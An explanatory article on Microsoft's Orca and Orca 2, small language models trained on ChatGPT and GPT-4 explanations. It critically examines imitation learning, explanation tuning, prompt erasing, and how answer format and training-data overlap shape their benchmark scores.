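# Microsoft's Orca and Orca 2: training small language models on GPT-4's explanations

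## Imitating a stronger model, and the finding that mostly its style carries over

Orca and Orca 2 are small language models that Microsoft Research presented in June and November 2023. Microsoft trained them on answers in which OpenAI's ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 explained how they arrived at a result. This raised the question of whether a small model trained on a large model's explanations picks up some of its reasoning or mostly its writing style. Newer models have long since surpassed both Orca models, but researchers were still running experiments on that question in 2025 and 2026.

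Both Orcas started from a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of general text. Orca's base model came from Meta's LLaMA family. It had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and had been trained on about a trillion tokens. A base model has learned a lot, but it often fails to do what a user asks.

Instruction tuning is the usual remedy. Developers take the base model and train it further on pairs of an instruction and a response. Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Orca*, give the example of an instruction to put scrambled words in grammatical order, the input "the quickly brown fox jumped", and the response "the brown fox jumped quickly". The model still predicts one token after another, but only the response counts toward the training loss. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How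 Far Can Camels Go?*, write that loss in a form equivalent to

L = −Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁), summed over the tokens tⱼ of the response,

so the model pays a penalty for every response token that it thought unlikely given what came before.

Having people write training responses is slow and expensive. In imitation, a stronger model, the teacher, writes them instead, and developers fine-tune a weaker model, the student, on the result.

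### What imitation leaves out

Training a small model on a large one's outputs is older than chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small classifier to match the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible answer, the wrong ones included. They use a picture of a BMW to explain why the wrong ones matter. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and the ratio between those two numbers carries information about how the classifier generalises. The bare label "BMW" carries none of it. Because such probabilities sit so close to zero, Hinton and colleagues flattened them with a temperature T, computing the probability of class i from the network's raw scores z as

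qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

and they trained the small network at the same high temperature. On handwritten digits, a small network that trained on ordinary labels made 146 test errors. A network of the same size that also matched the large network's softened probabilities made 74, and the large network itself made 67. They then removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test once they had corrected a single bias term, though it had never seen one.

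A developer who imitates ChatGPT works from the text it returns, so the training data shows which token the teacher produced at each position but not which alternatives came close. (OpenAI's interfaces did expose scores for the top five tokens, as Mukherjee and colleagues mention in a footnote.) The teacher's architecture and training data are also secret. It isn't obvious in advance how much of the teacher's ability a student can learn from so little information.

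Early results looked very good. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues built Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the authors compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's in a blind test, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed seventeen days later. It was a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Its developers claimed more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisked note that this was based on "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4". GPT-4 marked each answer to 80 questions out of ten, and Vicuna's total was 638 to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. Scoring this way overstates the quality of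 weak models. In the same exercise, the untuned LLaMA, which barely follows instructions, got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%. LMSYS also conceded that GPT-4 was a poor judge of maths and coding answers, and that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and maths.

### The Berkeley experiment

Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) built a model of this sort in *Koala*. Crowd workers rated it at least as good as ChatGPT in over half of cases, but it also stated falsehoods in a very confident tone. The group wondered whether small models pick up a large model's confidence before its accuracy. A month later, the same seven researchers, joined by Charlie Snell, published a test of this idea.

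In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. The main dataset, meant for imitating ChatGPT's whole range of behaviour, held about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from Discord channels. The wording of the requests varied far more than in a standard collection of academic tasks, but there was less variety in the kinds of task. Text generation, general questions and coding made up most of a sample of ShareGPT queries that the researchers sorted by hand, and their list of categories has no entry for maths or logic problems.

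They measured the students with human ratings and benchmarks. About 70 crowd workers compared answers from ChatGPT and a student, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. The comparisons used 255 prompts held out from training. The group left out coding and non-English prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions on topics Wikipedia covers) and HumanEval (writing small programs that have to run correctly).

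The crowd workers judged about 70% of the best student's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. An evaluation like Alpaca's or Vicuna's would have ended with that result, which suggests near parity. On the benchmarks, though, the students trained by broad imitation scored no better than their base models and sometimes worse, and adding data left their scores flat or lowered them. Ratings from the crowd workers, and from GPT-4 when the researchers used it as a judge, also stopped rising early.

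Natural Questions is the clearest case because the group also tried targeted imitation on it. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test and trained on those alone. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Student | Base model | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

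The 13B base model starts 11 points behind ChatGPT. Broad imitation lowers its score by 5 points, widening the gap to 16. Targeted imitation, with a small fraction of the examples, raises the base model's score by 7 points, narrowing the gap to 4. Imitation can therefore raise a benchmark score substantially when the training data resemble the test.

It is less clear what the student learned in either case. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a student trained on thousands of conversational ShareGPT dialogues may be marked wrong for giving the right answer inside a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Answer format probably also explains at least part of the gain from targeted imitation, since six thousand trivia pairs can teach a model to give short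 answers but can't contain many of the facts in the test.

The style measurements explain why the crowd workers were so impressed. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the 13B LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before imitation training, 50% after 20 million tokens of imitation data, and 81% after 150 million. ChatGPT itself used a list again only 83% of the time when it answered the same prompt twice. The correlation between the lengths of the two models' answers rose from −0.11 to 0.62, close to the 0.67 between two sets of ChatGPT answers. LLaMA picked up the authoritative tone fastest. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers authoritative before training and 99% after the first 20 million tokens.

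In one example, the group asked ChatGPT and the student how one reinforcement-learning method (actor-critic) improves on another (REINFORCE). Both replied with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's content was mostly correct and the student's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject has little besides the format to judge them by. Some of what carried over was useful, since the students also learned to decline nasty requests as ChatGPT does and produced less toxic text than their base models.

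### Two claims, unequally supported

Gudibande and colleagues drew two conclusions, and they are worth keeping apart because Orca was an answer to only one of them.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* argues that matching ChatGPT across the board by imitation alone would take an enormous dataset and "far more diverse and higher quality imitation data than is currently available". It reasons that ChatGPT captured more knowledge from the web than LLaMA did, and that a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data can't make up the difference. In the paper's view, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it gained in pre-training, so training a student model on answers beyond that knowledge may teach it to guess.

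The other conclusion is that using a better base model helps more than adding imitation data. Scores rose steadily as the base model grew from 1.5 to 7 to 13 billion parameters, while adding more ChatGPT text barely changed them. The smallest model is GPT-2 and the others are LLaMA, so the comparison mixes size with differences in pre-training (the group says it uses size as a proxy for quality). The conclusion also holds only for broad imitation. In the table above, moving from the 7B to the 13B base model adds 3 points, while targeted imitation adds 5 or 7.

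The base-model claim has held up well under independent testing. Wang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained several base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mix of human and GPT-written data. The average score over six tests was 26.2 for Pythia, 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for LLaMA-2.

The flat curves have not held up as well. When Wang and colleagues trained the 13B LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations, MMLU went from 42.3 to 49.3 and a test of grade-school maths from 14.5 to 27.0, though question answering across languages dropped from 43.2 to 30.5. They answered the Berkeley group by name, arguing that imitation data can bring significant gains if it covers a wide enough range of skills. The Vicuna team's follow-up, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), has results for different amounts of ShareGPT data on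 the 7B LLaMA:

| Training data | MMLU | GPT-4's mark for chat answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| 184 million tokens | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |

The right-hand column repeats the Berkeley finding. Three thousand conversations were enough to teach nearly everything that earns a high score with GPT-4 as the judge. But the scores in the MMLU column keep rising, which they shouldn't if only style transfers. The groups used different data mixes and training recipes, and it's hard to tell from the outside which difference matters. The rise also doesn't prove that the student acquired new knowledge, since practice at answering questions might bring out more of the knowledge LLaMA already had.

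In the ICLR version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, the Berkeley group (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) softened its claim that matching ChatGPT "would require" the huge and varied dataset to "may require". The group also added a summarisation test, on which broad imitation helped. The 13B student's score for word overlap with reference summaries rose from 27.3 to 30.7, compared with 33.6 for targeted imitation and 39.9 for ChatGPT. But the text still says that broad imitation brought no improvement on any benchmark they measured.

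They also list some confounders. ChatGPT may have seen the benchmark questions in training, which would inflate the gap. They only trained students to reproduce the teacher's text, and using the teacher to give feedback in reinforcement learning might work better. They also collected their data in simple ways, mostly by gathering what users had posted online, and selecting queries more deliberately could have been more effective.

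The last confounder matters most here. The experimenters did not routinely ask ChatGPT to show its work, and the training set had few problems where showing work would help. Wang and colleagues had already found a hint that this could make a difference. Among the dozen datasets they tried separately, the best for grade-school maths was a collection of step-by-step solutions written by people, which raised the 13B LLaMA's score from 14.5 to 40.0. They suspect it did so well largely because it contained many such problems.

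Mukherjee and colleagues quoted the Berkeley group's conditions on the size and diversity of the data and replied that both were attainable. They accepted that student models like Vicuna had learned their teacher's style but not its reasoning. They blamed this on the narrow range of training tasks and on answers that came without explanations. The Berkeley results can't settle whether the fault lay in imitation itself or in the training data, because every student in them trained on the same kind of text.

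## How Orca was trained on explanations, and what its scores show

Microsoft trained Orca from the same base model as Vicuna but on different text. It gave ChatGPT five million questions and instructions, and GPT-4 one million of the same ones, with requests to explain the answers. It then trained Orca to reproduce their responses. Mukherjee and colleagues call this method explanation tuning, and they call the explanations and worked solutions "explanation traces". A trace is text that ChatGPT or GPT-4 writes on request, and it doesn't record the model's internal computation.

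### Five million queries and sixteen system messages

The queries came from FLAN-v2, a public collection in which Google researchers rewrote existing language datasets as instructions. It contains 1,836 tasks, according to *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023). Mukherjee and colleagues used four of its five parts and left out the dialogues, which often lacked the context ChatGPT would need for a useful reply.

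| Part of FLAN-v2 | Tasks | Queries available | Queries used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 18 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| NiV2 | 1,560 | 5 million | 440,000 |
| Flan 2021 | 142 | over 28.9 million | 2.5 million |
| T0 | 193 | 85.7 million | 2 million |

CoT stands for chain of thought, which means writing out steps before an answer. This part contains maths word problems, science questions and common-sense puzzles, and the team used all of it. They took up to 300 queries per task from NiV2. For the two largest parts, they repeatedly picked a task at random and then a query from that task, which kept the biggest tasks from dominating the sample. All the queries were zero-shot, with no worked examples. The CoT part, whose queries all require step-by-step answers, makes up only about 3% of the total, and the team lists as a limitation that the training data underrepresent maths, coding and reasoning.

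The team then wrote 16 system messages, short texts placed before the query that tell the model how to respond. One is empty. Others ask for a detailed answer, for step-by-step thinking with a justification, or for an explanation that a five-year-old could follow. Two, which the team used only with multiple-choice questions, ask for the correct answer first and then for an explanation of why the other options are wrong. Since GPT-4 gave the answer before the explanation, the explanation can't have helped it find the answer.

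One CoT item shows what the messages changed. The task is to decide which of two sentences is illogical, that people in the desert often look forward to flood or that they often look forward to rain. The human answer in FLAN gives one reason, that floods cause damage, and picks the flood sentence. GPT-4, under a message asking it to think step by step, explains why desert dwellers would dread a flood and then why they would welcome rain before it picks the flood sentence. It reaches the same answer for the same main reason, but it also checks the other option and repeats itself a good deal.

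Each training example consists of a system message, a query and the teacher's response. The student is given the system message and query and learns to predict the response, using the usual instruction-tuning loss over the teacher's tokens yₜ: −Σ log p(yₜ | system message, query, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). The student is thus given the same instructions as the teacher, which Orca 2 later changed through prompt erasing. FLAN includes reference answers, but the Orca paper describes no step that checks the teachers' responses against them and discards the wrong ones, so Orca may have trained on a fair number of wrong answers with detailed explanations.

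### ChatGPT first, then GPT-4

ChatGPT answered all five million queries, and GPT-4 answered a random one million of them. Orca trained for four passes through the ChatGPT answers, then four through the GPT-4 answers.

Mukherjee and colleagues give two reasons for training Orca on ChatGPT's responses before GPT-4's. The first is the gap in capacity between Orca and GPT-4. Earlier work on distillation had found that a small student model learns better if a mid-sized teacher comes between it and a very large one. GPT-4's responses were on average one and a half times as long as ChatGPT's. The team assumed that longer explanations are harder to imitate, so Orca would move from easier material to harder.

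The other reason is money and time. GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as ChatGPT per prompt token and 30 times as much per response token. Microsoft's cloud service allowed 18 requests a minute to GPT-4 and 300 to ChatGPT. At that rate, a single GPT-4 endpoint would have needed more than six months for all five million queries. Using several endpoints, the team collected the ChatGPT data in two weeks and the smaller GPT-4 set in three weeks.

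Training took 160 hours for the first stage and 40 for the second on 20 Nvidia A100 processors, or 4,000 processor-hours altogether.

The team tested the ChatGPT stage with an ablation, rerunning the training without it. The version of Orca trained only on the million GPT-4 responses averaged 37.18 on a set of exam questions, and the full version averaged 41.7. The ChatGPT stage clearly helped, but it also added four million queries that the other version wasn't trained on, so the extra 4.5 points could just as well come from more data as from an easier first teacher. To separate the two, the team would have had to keep the number of queries fixed and vary only the teacher or the order.

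### The headline results

Mukherjee and colleagues compared Orca with Vicuna, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in three main ways. They had GPT-4 grade answers to open-ended prompts. They tested the models on AGIEval, which has multiple-choice questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, the American admission tests for college and law school. They also used Big-Bench Hard, a set of tasks, many of them logic puzzles, on which earlier language models had scored below the average human rater.

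| | Vicuna 13B | Orca 13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's marks, as % of ChatGPT's | 85.2 | 94.8 | 100 | – |
| AGIEval, % correct | 29.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 62.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard, % correct | 23.3 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 67.4 |

The first row deserves the least weight because, as the team acknowledges, GPT-4 tends to give higher marks to whichever answer comes first and to the long answers that models trained on its output produce. On one of the three prompt sets, Vicuna's mark was 77.1% of ChatGPT's when ChatGPT's answer came first and 84.9% when Vicuna's did. Orca's mark on that set was also 84.9% with ChatGPT's answer first, so changing the order made as much difference as replacing Vicuna with Orca.

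AGIEval is a better test because it has answer keys, and Orca leads Vicuna on it by 12.4 points. More than half of that lead comes from two of the eight subtests, both of them reading comprehension. When given the passage, Orca scored 76.7 on SAT English against Vicuna's 44.2, and 57.3 on LSAT reading against 32.7. The gains elsewhere were smaller. On SAT maths, Orca scored 32.3 and Vicuna 28.6. On the LSAT's analytical section, which involves working out arrangements from a list of rules, Orca scored 21.3 and Vicuna 20.4, while guessing among the five options would average 20.

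Orca's written solutions could also be shaky where the answer was right. In one of the paper's case studies it finds the two short sides of a right triangle from their ratio, 5 to 12, and a hypotenuse of 13. It sets up the correct equation and gets 5 and 12, but it justifies the equation by stating that the hypotenuse is the sum of the squares of the other sides. (The square of the hypotenuse is.)

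According to the paper's abstract, Orca matches ChatGPT on Big-Bench Hard and improves on Vicuna by more than 100%. The parity with ChatGPT relies heavily on one task, working out from a schedule when someone was free, on which Orca scored 72.0 and ChatGPT 35.6. ChatGPT's average over the other 22 tasks is slightly higher than Orca's. The comparison with Vicuna has a different weakness.

### How much of the lead over Vicuna is answer format

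For the multiple-choice tests, the prompt ended in an unfinished sentence such as "Among A through D, the answer is", and the scoring program compared only the first capital letter of the response with the answer key. Taken literally, this rule marks a reply that begins "The answer is B" as wrong, because its first capital is a T. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the rule penalises models that give the right letter later in the response. They applied it to every model, but some models were more likely than others to lose marks because of it.

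A model that can't reason at all should score near chance. A score far below that usually means that the scoring program failed to read the model's answers, and Vicuna's scores suggest that this happened constantly. One task asks for the order of seven objects and offers seven options, so guessing would give about 14%, but Vicuna got 1.2%. On a task that asks which of two nearly identical sentences is sarcastic, it got 28.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The team also found Vicuna's output on a test of truthfulness so irregular that labelling it by hand took them much longer than for the other models.

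*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna on Big-Bench Hard in the same month, with three worked examples in each prompt. Vicuna scored 37.1, the same as the untuned LLaMA. The paper also tested StableVicuna, a version trained further on human feedback, with and without the examples. The examples raised its score by 19 points to 37.5, doubling it. Three examples can show a model what an answer should look like, though they may also clarify the task. If 37.1 is the fairer figure for Vicuna, Orca's lead shrinks from 113% to about 34%. That probably overcorrects, since Orca got no examples, but a large part of the 113% lead seems to come from a difference in answer format.

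Following the format is worth something to a user, of course. It just isn't what the paper set out to show.

### The experiment that is missing

Even if at least half of Orca's lead over Vicuna survives, its cause is unclear. Orca trained on about 70 times as many examples, used academic tasks instead of user chats, had GPT-4 as an additional teacher, and learned from explanations. Mukherjee and colleagues credit the explanations along with the scale and variety of the data, but they never tested the explanations separately. They could have done so by training the same LLaMA model on the same five million queries with FLAN's own answers, which are mostly short. A score of 45 on Big-Bench Hard would have meant that explanation tuning was a modest refinement, while a score of 25 would have made the paper's case very strong.

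There is some reason to expect a high score even without explanations. Flan-T5 is an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained on FLAN with its original answers and no text from GPT-4. In tests by Chia and colleagues, it scored 43.9 on Big-Bench Hard with three examples and about 39.5 with none. Flan-T5 has a different base model from Orca, and they scored it differently, so the gap to Orca's 49.7 doesn't measure the value of explanations. But a small model can clearly score well after training on FLAN's queries without them. FLAN also contains many multiple-choice questions, and Longpre and colleagues varied how the options appear, which is good practice for this kind of test. The Berkeley group had found that imitation raises a benchmark score when the training data resemble the benchmark, and Orca's data resemble AGIEval and Big-Bench Hard far more than ShareGPT's chats do.

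The same paper by Longpre and colleagues may contain the closest thing to evidence on the other side. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on FLAN with and without the CoT part, whose answers include explanations by people. Leaving out this small part of the data lowered the zero-shot score on Big-Bench Hard from 26.2 to 18.2. However, they removed the questions along with the explanations. The score also fell with two omissions unrelated to explanations, to 18.4 without the tasks that FLAN creates by swapping questions and answers, and to 15.1 without the balancing of data sources.

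Overlap between training and test data is a smaller worry. Longpre and colleagues kept Big-Bench Hard out of FLAN, and Orca's team used only the part of T0 that excludes the larger benchmark Big-Bench Hard was drawn from. The doubtful case is AQuA-RAT, the algebra subtest of AGIEval. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) describes its source dataset as having roughly 100,000 problems with five options each. The CoT part of FLAN contains maths word problems, but neither the Orca paper nor *The Flan Collection* lists the datasets behind it, so it is unclear whether they include AQuA-RAT's training questions. If they do, Orca gained little from them, since it scored 27.9 on the subtest and guessing would give 20.

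### The rerun against ChatGPT

Five months later, Microsoft tested Orca again as a baseline for Orca 2. In *Orca 2*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) asked every model to end its response with a clearly marked final answer, and their program searched for that answer using a long list of patterns. They still used zero-shot prompts and a ChatGPT interface with the same version label as before. The table compares the June and November scores. Orca's November score for Big-Bench Hard is the average of its scores on the 23 tasks.

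| | Orca, June | Orca, November | ChatGPT, June | ChatGPT, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard | 49.7 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 55.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 27.9 | 27.2 | 31.9 | 55.1 |
| SAT maths | 32.3 | 32.3 | 42.7 | 65.0 |
| LSAT analytical | 21.3 | 18.3 | 24.4 | 22.6 |

In Microsoft's second measurement, ChatGPT leads Orca by 7.5 points on Big-Bench Hard, contradicting the earlier claim of parity. On the scheduling task that Orca's June result had depended on, ChatGPT's score rose from 35.6 to 64.0, about level with Orca's 63.6.

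The June prompt pushed a model to name a letter at once, while the November prompt left room to work the problem out first. With the November prompt, ChatGPT gained more than 20 points on both maths tests and GPT-4 gained about as much, going from 40.6 to 65.8 on AQuA-RAT, but Orca gained nothing. One would expect Orca to benefit too if it had learned to reason from its teachers' worked solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that usually take several steps, Mitra and colleagues measured 26.5 for Orca and 79.4 for ChatGPT.

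The prompt may not explain the whole jump in ChatGPT's and GPT-4's scores on the exam questions, because the June scores came from AGIEval's creators and OpenAI updated its models often. Orca may also have started to lose marks for its answer format. On a toxicity test in the same paper, it produced the requested format 79% of the time, while the newer models did so over 96% of the time. Some of Orca's correct maths answers may not have been counted, as probably happened to Vicuna in June.

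Orca did keep a lead on some tests. It scored 81.8 on RACE, a set of English reading-comprehension exams, against 67.9 for ChatGPT, although Mitra and colleagues note that another group had measured ChatGPT's score as 9 points higher. On questions about what would have happened if an event had gone differently, Orca scored 90.2 and ChatGPT 85.8. This fits the June results, in which Orca did best when the material it needed was in the prompt and worst when it had to calculate.

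### Permission, release and outside copies

All the training responses came through Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms at the time barred customers from using its output to develop competing models, which made projects like this legally awkward for most companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and may well have had its own arrangement. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the service's prices and rate limits in detail but don't mention such an arrangement or discuss whether they had permission.

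Mukherjee and colleagues wrote that they were working with Microsoft's lawyers to release the difference between Orca's weights and LLaMA's, which would have let anyone with LLaMA rebuild Orca. They gave a web address for the release, but in November Mitra and colleagues used that address for Orca 2's weights. Neither the Orca 2 paper nor Microsoft's project page for the Orca models mentions a release of the first Orca's weights. The project page restricts the models to research settings.

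Outside developers built their own versions of the recipe. OpenOrca was a public attempt to recreate the dataset, and StableBeluga and Dolphin were models trained in a similar way. Mitra and colleagues write, in a single sentence and without scores, that both models improved substantially on ordinary instruction-tuned models. This makes it more plausible that the recipe works outside Microsoft, but it is weak evidence about which part of the recipe causes the improvement. A copy of the whole recipe has the same confound unless someone also trains a model on the same queries without the explanations.

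## How Orca 2 was taught to choose a strategy, and where it improved

GPT-4 can often answer a hard question directly. A small model trained on such answers may learn to do the same, even when it lacks the capacity to get the answer right. Mitra and colleagues therefore argued that the best strategy for a small model can differ from its teacher's. Explanation tuning, the method behind the first Orca, did not account for this difference. It relied on 16 general system messages, and a message that suits one task can produce a poor answer on another.

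Their example is a five-sentence story in scrambled order. In paraphrase, the sentences are:

1. He was frightened until he learned that she was unhurt.
2. He often saw terrible crashes, and they upset him.
3. One day Bruce had to go to a crash.
4. Bruce was a traffic policeman.
5. He recognised his friend Tanya's car.

The right order is 42351. The team gave GPT-4 the puzzle under four system messages.

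| System message | GPT-4's answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 43152 (wrong) | None |
| Think step by step | 43521 (wrong) | Picks the next sentence each time without saying why |
| Answer, then explain | 43152 (wrong) | The explanation gives the right order |
| Steps written for this task | 42351 (right) | Works through theme, causes and opening sentence |

When the message asked GPT-4 to answer first and then explain, it answered 43152, but its explanation put the story in the correct order, 42351. Training a student model on that response would teach it to give a wrong answer followed by a sound explanation of a different one. The successful message told GPT-4 to identify the theme, look for causes and effects, find the opening sentence, rearrange the rest, and only then write down the numbers.

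### Hiding the instructions from the student

Mitra and colleagues use the term cautious reasoning for deciding how to approach a given task. The options include answering directly, working step by step, recalling relevant facts before answering, and extracting the relevant parts of a text first. They trained Orca 2 to make this choice in four steps:

1. Collect a wide range of tasks.
2. Decide which strategy each task needs, using Orca's performance as a guide.
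3. Write a system message that spells out the strategy, and collect the teacher's responses to it.
4. Replace that message with a generic one when training the student.

The last step is prompt erasing. Suppose the teacher writes a response y to a query x under a detailed message s. The first Orca saw the same message in training. For Orca 2, a generic message g takes the place of s in the training loss:

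−Σ log p(yₜ | g, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

A student that sees the detailed message s can predict that the response will open with the story's theme, because s includes that instruction. The generic message only describes the model as Orca, a cautious and helpful assistant that follows instructions carefully. It is the same for every task, so it carries no information about strategy. To predict how the response will begin, the student has to recognise the kind of problem from the scrambled sentences. It therefore has to learn when to use the procedure as well as how to carry it out. Users also don't have to write the detailed message.

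Microsoft's team sorted 1,448 FLAN tasks by hand into 126 sub-categories, so that all the tasks in a sub-category could share a system message. This teaches Orca 2 to match its approach to the kind of task, but gives it little reason to treat an easy question differently from a hard one of the same kind.

It's also unclear how carefully the team matched strategies to the student model. *Better Teachers Make Better Students*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the team tried each strategy on LLaMA-2 and kept whichever scored best. Mitra and colleagues don't describe such a search and write only that Orca's performance guided the decision.

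### The training data

The new dataset contains about 817,000 examples from four sources.

| Source | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 602,000 | Zero-shot queries, with responses that follow the chosen strategies |
| Few-shot | 55,000 | Data from the first Orca, regrouped so that three to five solved examples come before the question |
| Maths | 160,000 | Problems from ten collections, including the training questions of GSM8K and AQuA-RAT |
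| Synthetic | 2,000 | Doctor–patient conversations written by GPT-4, for practice at summarising |

The team started from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, the successor to the first Orca's base model. They trained both for one pass on FLAN with its original answers, then for three passes on the first Orca's five million ChatGPT responses. Finally, they trained for four passes on a mix of the million older GPT-4 responses and the new dataset. Training the 13B model took 80 hours on 32 A100 processors, or 2,560 processor-hours, compared with 4,000 for the first Orca.

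The stage on FLAN's original answers produced a 13B model trained without any GPT-4 explanations. Its benchmark scores could have filled the largest gap in the first Orca paper by showing how much the later stages added, but Mitra and colleagues don't report them.

### Six reasoning benchmarks

Four of the six tests, AGIEval, Big-Bench Hard, RACE and GSM8K, were also used in the first Orca's rerun against ChatGPT. CRASS is the set of questions about what would have happened if an event had gone differently. DROP has passages followed by questions that require counting, adding or sorting. LLaMA-2-Chat is Meta's chat version of LLaMA-2, and WizardLM is a version that other developers fine-tuned on automatically generated complex instructions. All scores are zero-shot, and the Orca 2 scores were obtained with an empty system message.

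| | AGIEval | Big-Bench Hard | CRASS | DROP | RACE | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 13B | 49.9 | 50.2 | 86.9 | 58.0 | 82.9 | 59.1 |
| Orca 13B | 45.7 | 47.8 | 90.2 | 53.6 | 81.8 | 26.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 38.9 | 33.6 | 61.3 | 40.7 | 62.7 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 46.7 | 44.7 | 74.8 | 54.1 | 68.8 | 52.0 |
| WizardLM 70B | 48.7 | 51.1 | 86.1 | 59.6 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
| ChatGPT | 53.1 | 55.4 | 85.8 | 64.4 | 67.9 | 79.4 |
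| GPT-4 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 94.5 | 71.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 |

In their announcement, Mitra and colleagues claimed that Orca 2 performs similarly to or better than models 5 to 10 times larger. The averages of the six scores are consistent with this claim: 64.5 for Orca 2, 56.9 for the 70B LLaMA-2-Chat and 66.3 for the 70B WizardLM. But the first Orca averages 57.6, so it already scored slightly higher than the 70B LLaMA-2-Chat on these tests.

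Answer format again accounts for part of the results. The 13B LLaMA-2-Chat got about 14% on two yes-or-no tasks in Big-Bench Hard, where guessing would give 50%. The 13B WizardLM got 1.1%, 1.6% and 0.0% on three two-option tasks. Orca 2 also scored far below chance once, with 10.8% at judging whether an argument is valid, so the effect of format doesn't always favour it. Mitra and colleagues concede that better answer extraction could raise every model's scores.

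The comparison with the first Orca says more about the new method, and here the training data matter a great deal. DROP, RACE and GSM8K are in-domain benchmarks for Orca 2, because the team trained it on those tests' own training questions. Mitra and colleagues disclose this but don't split their results accordingly. Averaging their scores separately gives:

| | Orca 13B | Orca 2 13B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
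| In-domain (DROP, RACE, GSM8K) | 54.0 | 66.7 | 12.7 |
| Other three (AGIEval, Big-Bench Hard, CRASS) | 61.2 | 62.3 | 1.1 |

GSM8K alone, where the score rose from 26.5 to 59.1, accounts for 86% of the in-domain gain. Orca 2 got much better at grade-school maths, and the test questions were new to it. But practice on thousands of similar problems is enough to explain that improvement, without a new theory of strategies.

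Even the 1.1-point gain overstates Orca 2's improvement on unfamiliar tasks. One of AGIEval's nine subtests is AQuA-RAT, whose training questions were in Orca 2's maths data, although the paper doesn't list it as an in-domain benchmark. Orca 2 scored 42.9 on that subtest, compared with 27.2 for the first Orca. Leaving it out cuts the gain on the three supposedly unfamiliar benchmarks to about 0.6 points. Orca 2 also had a better base model, LLaMA-2 instead of LLaMA. When Wang and colleagues gave 7B versions of both the same fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 averaged 7.4 points more. Their tests and model size were different, so one can't simply subtract that figure from Orca 2's gain, but it suggests that cautious reasoning brought little broad improvement.

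The best sign of transfer is the SAT maths score, which rose from 32.3 to 49.1. The team doesn't list SAT questions among its training data, so the maths practice (or the better base model) seems to have helped on a different exam. The average of AGIEval's other seven subtests rose by less than a point.

### No separate test of prompt erasing

The main results don't isolate the effect of prompt erasing, because Microsoft made several other changes between Orca and Orca 2. It changed the base model, added the FLAN stage, the maths problems and the benchmarks' training questions, and collected new responses. Measuring the effect of prompt erasing alone would require training two student models from the same base model on the same responses, keeping the detailed messages for only one of them.

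Mitra and colleagues ran one narrower experiment, on story reordering. They had GPT-4 solve 5,000 scrambled stories with a task-specific system message, erased the message, and mixed the solutions into Orca 2's training data. They then tested Orca 2 on other stories from the same source, after removing any that appear in FLAN's training questions. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 with several system messages, as well as ChatGPT, the first Orca, LLaMA and WizardLM. They conclude that synthetic data and prompt erasing could make Orca 2 a specialist.

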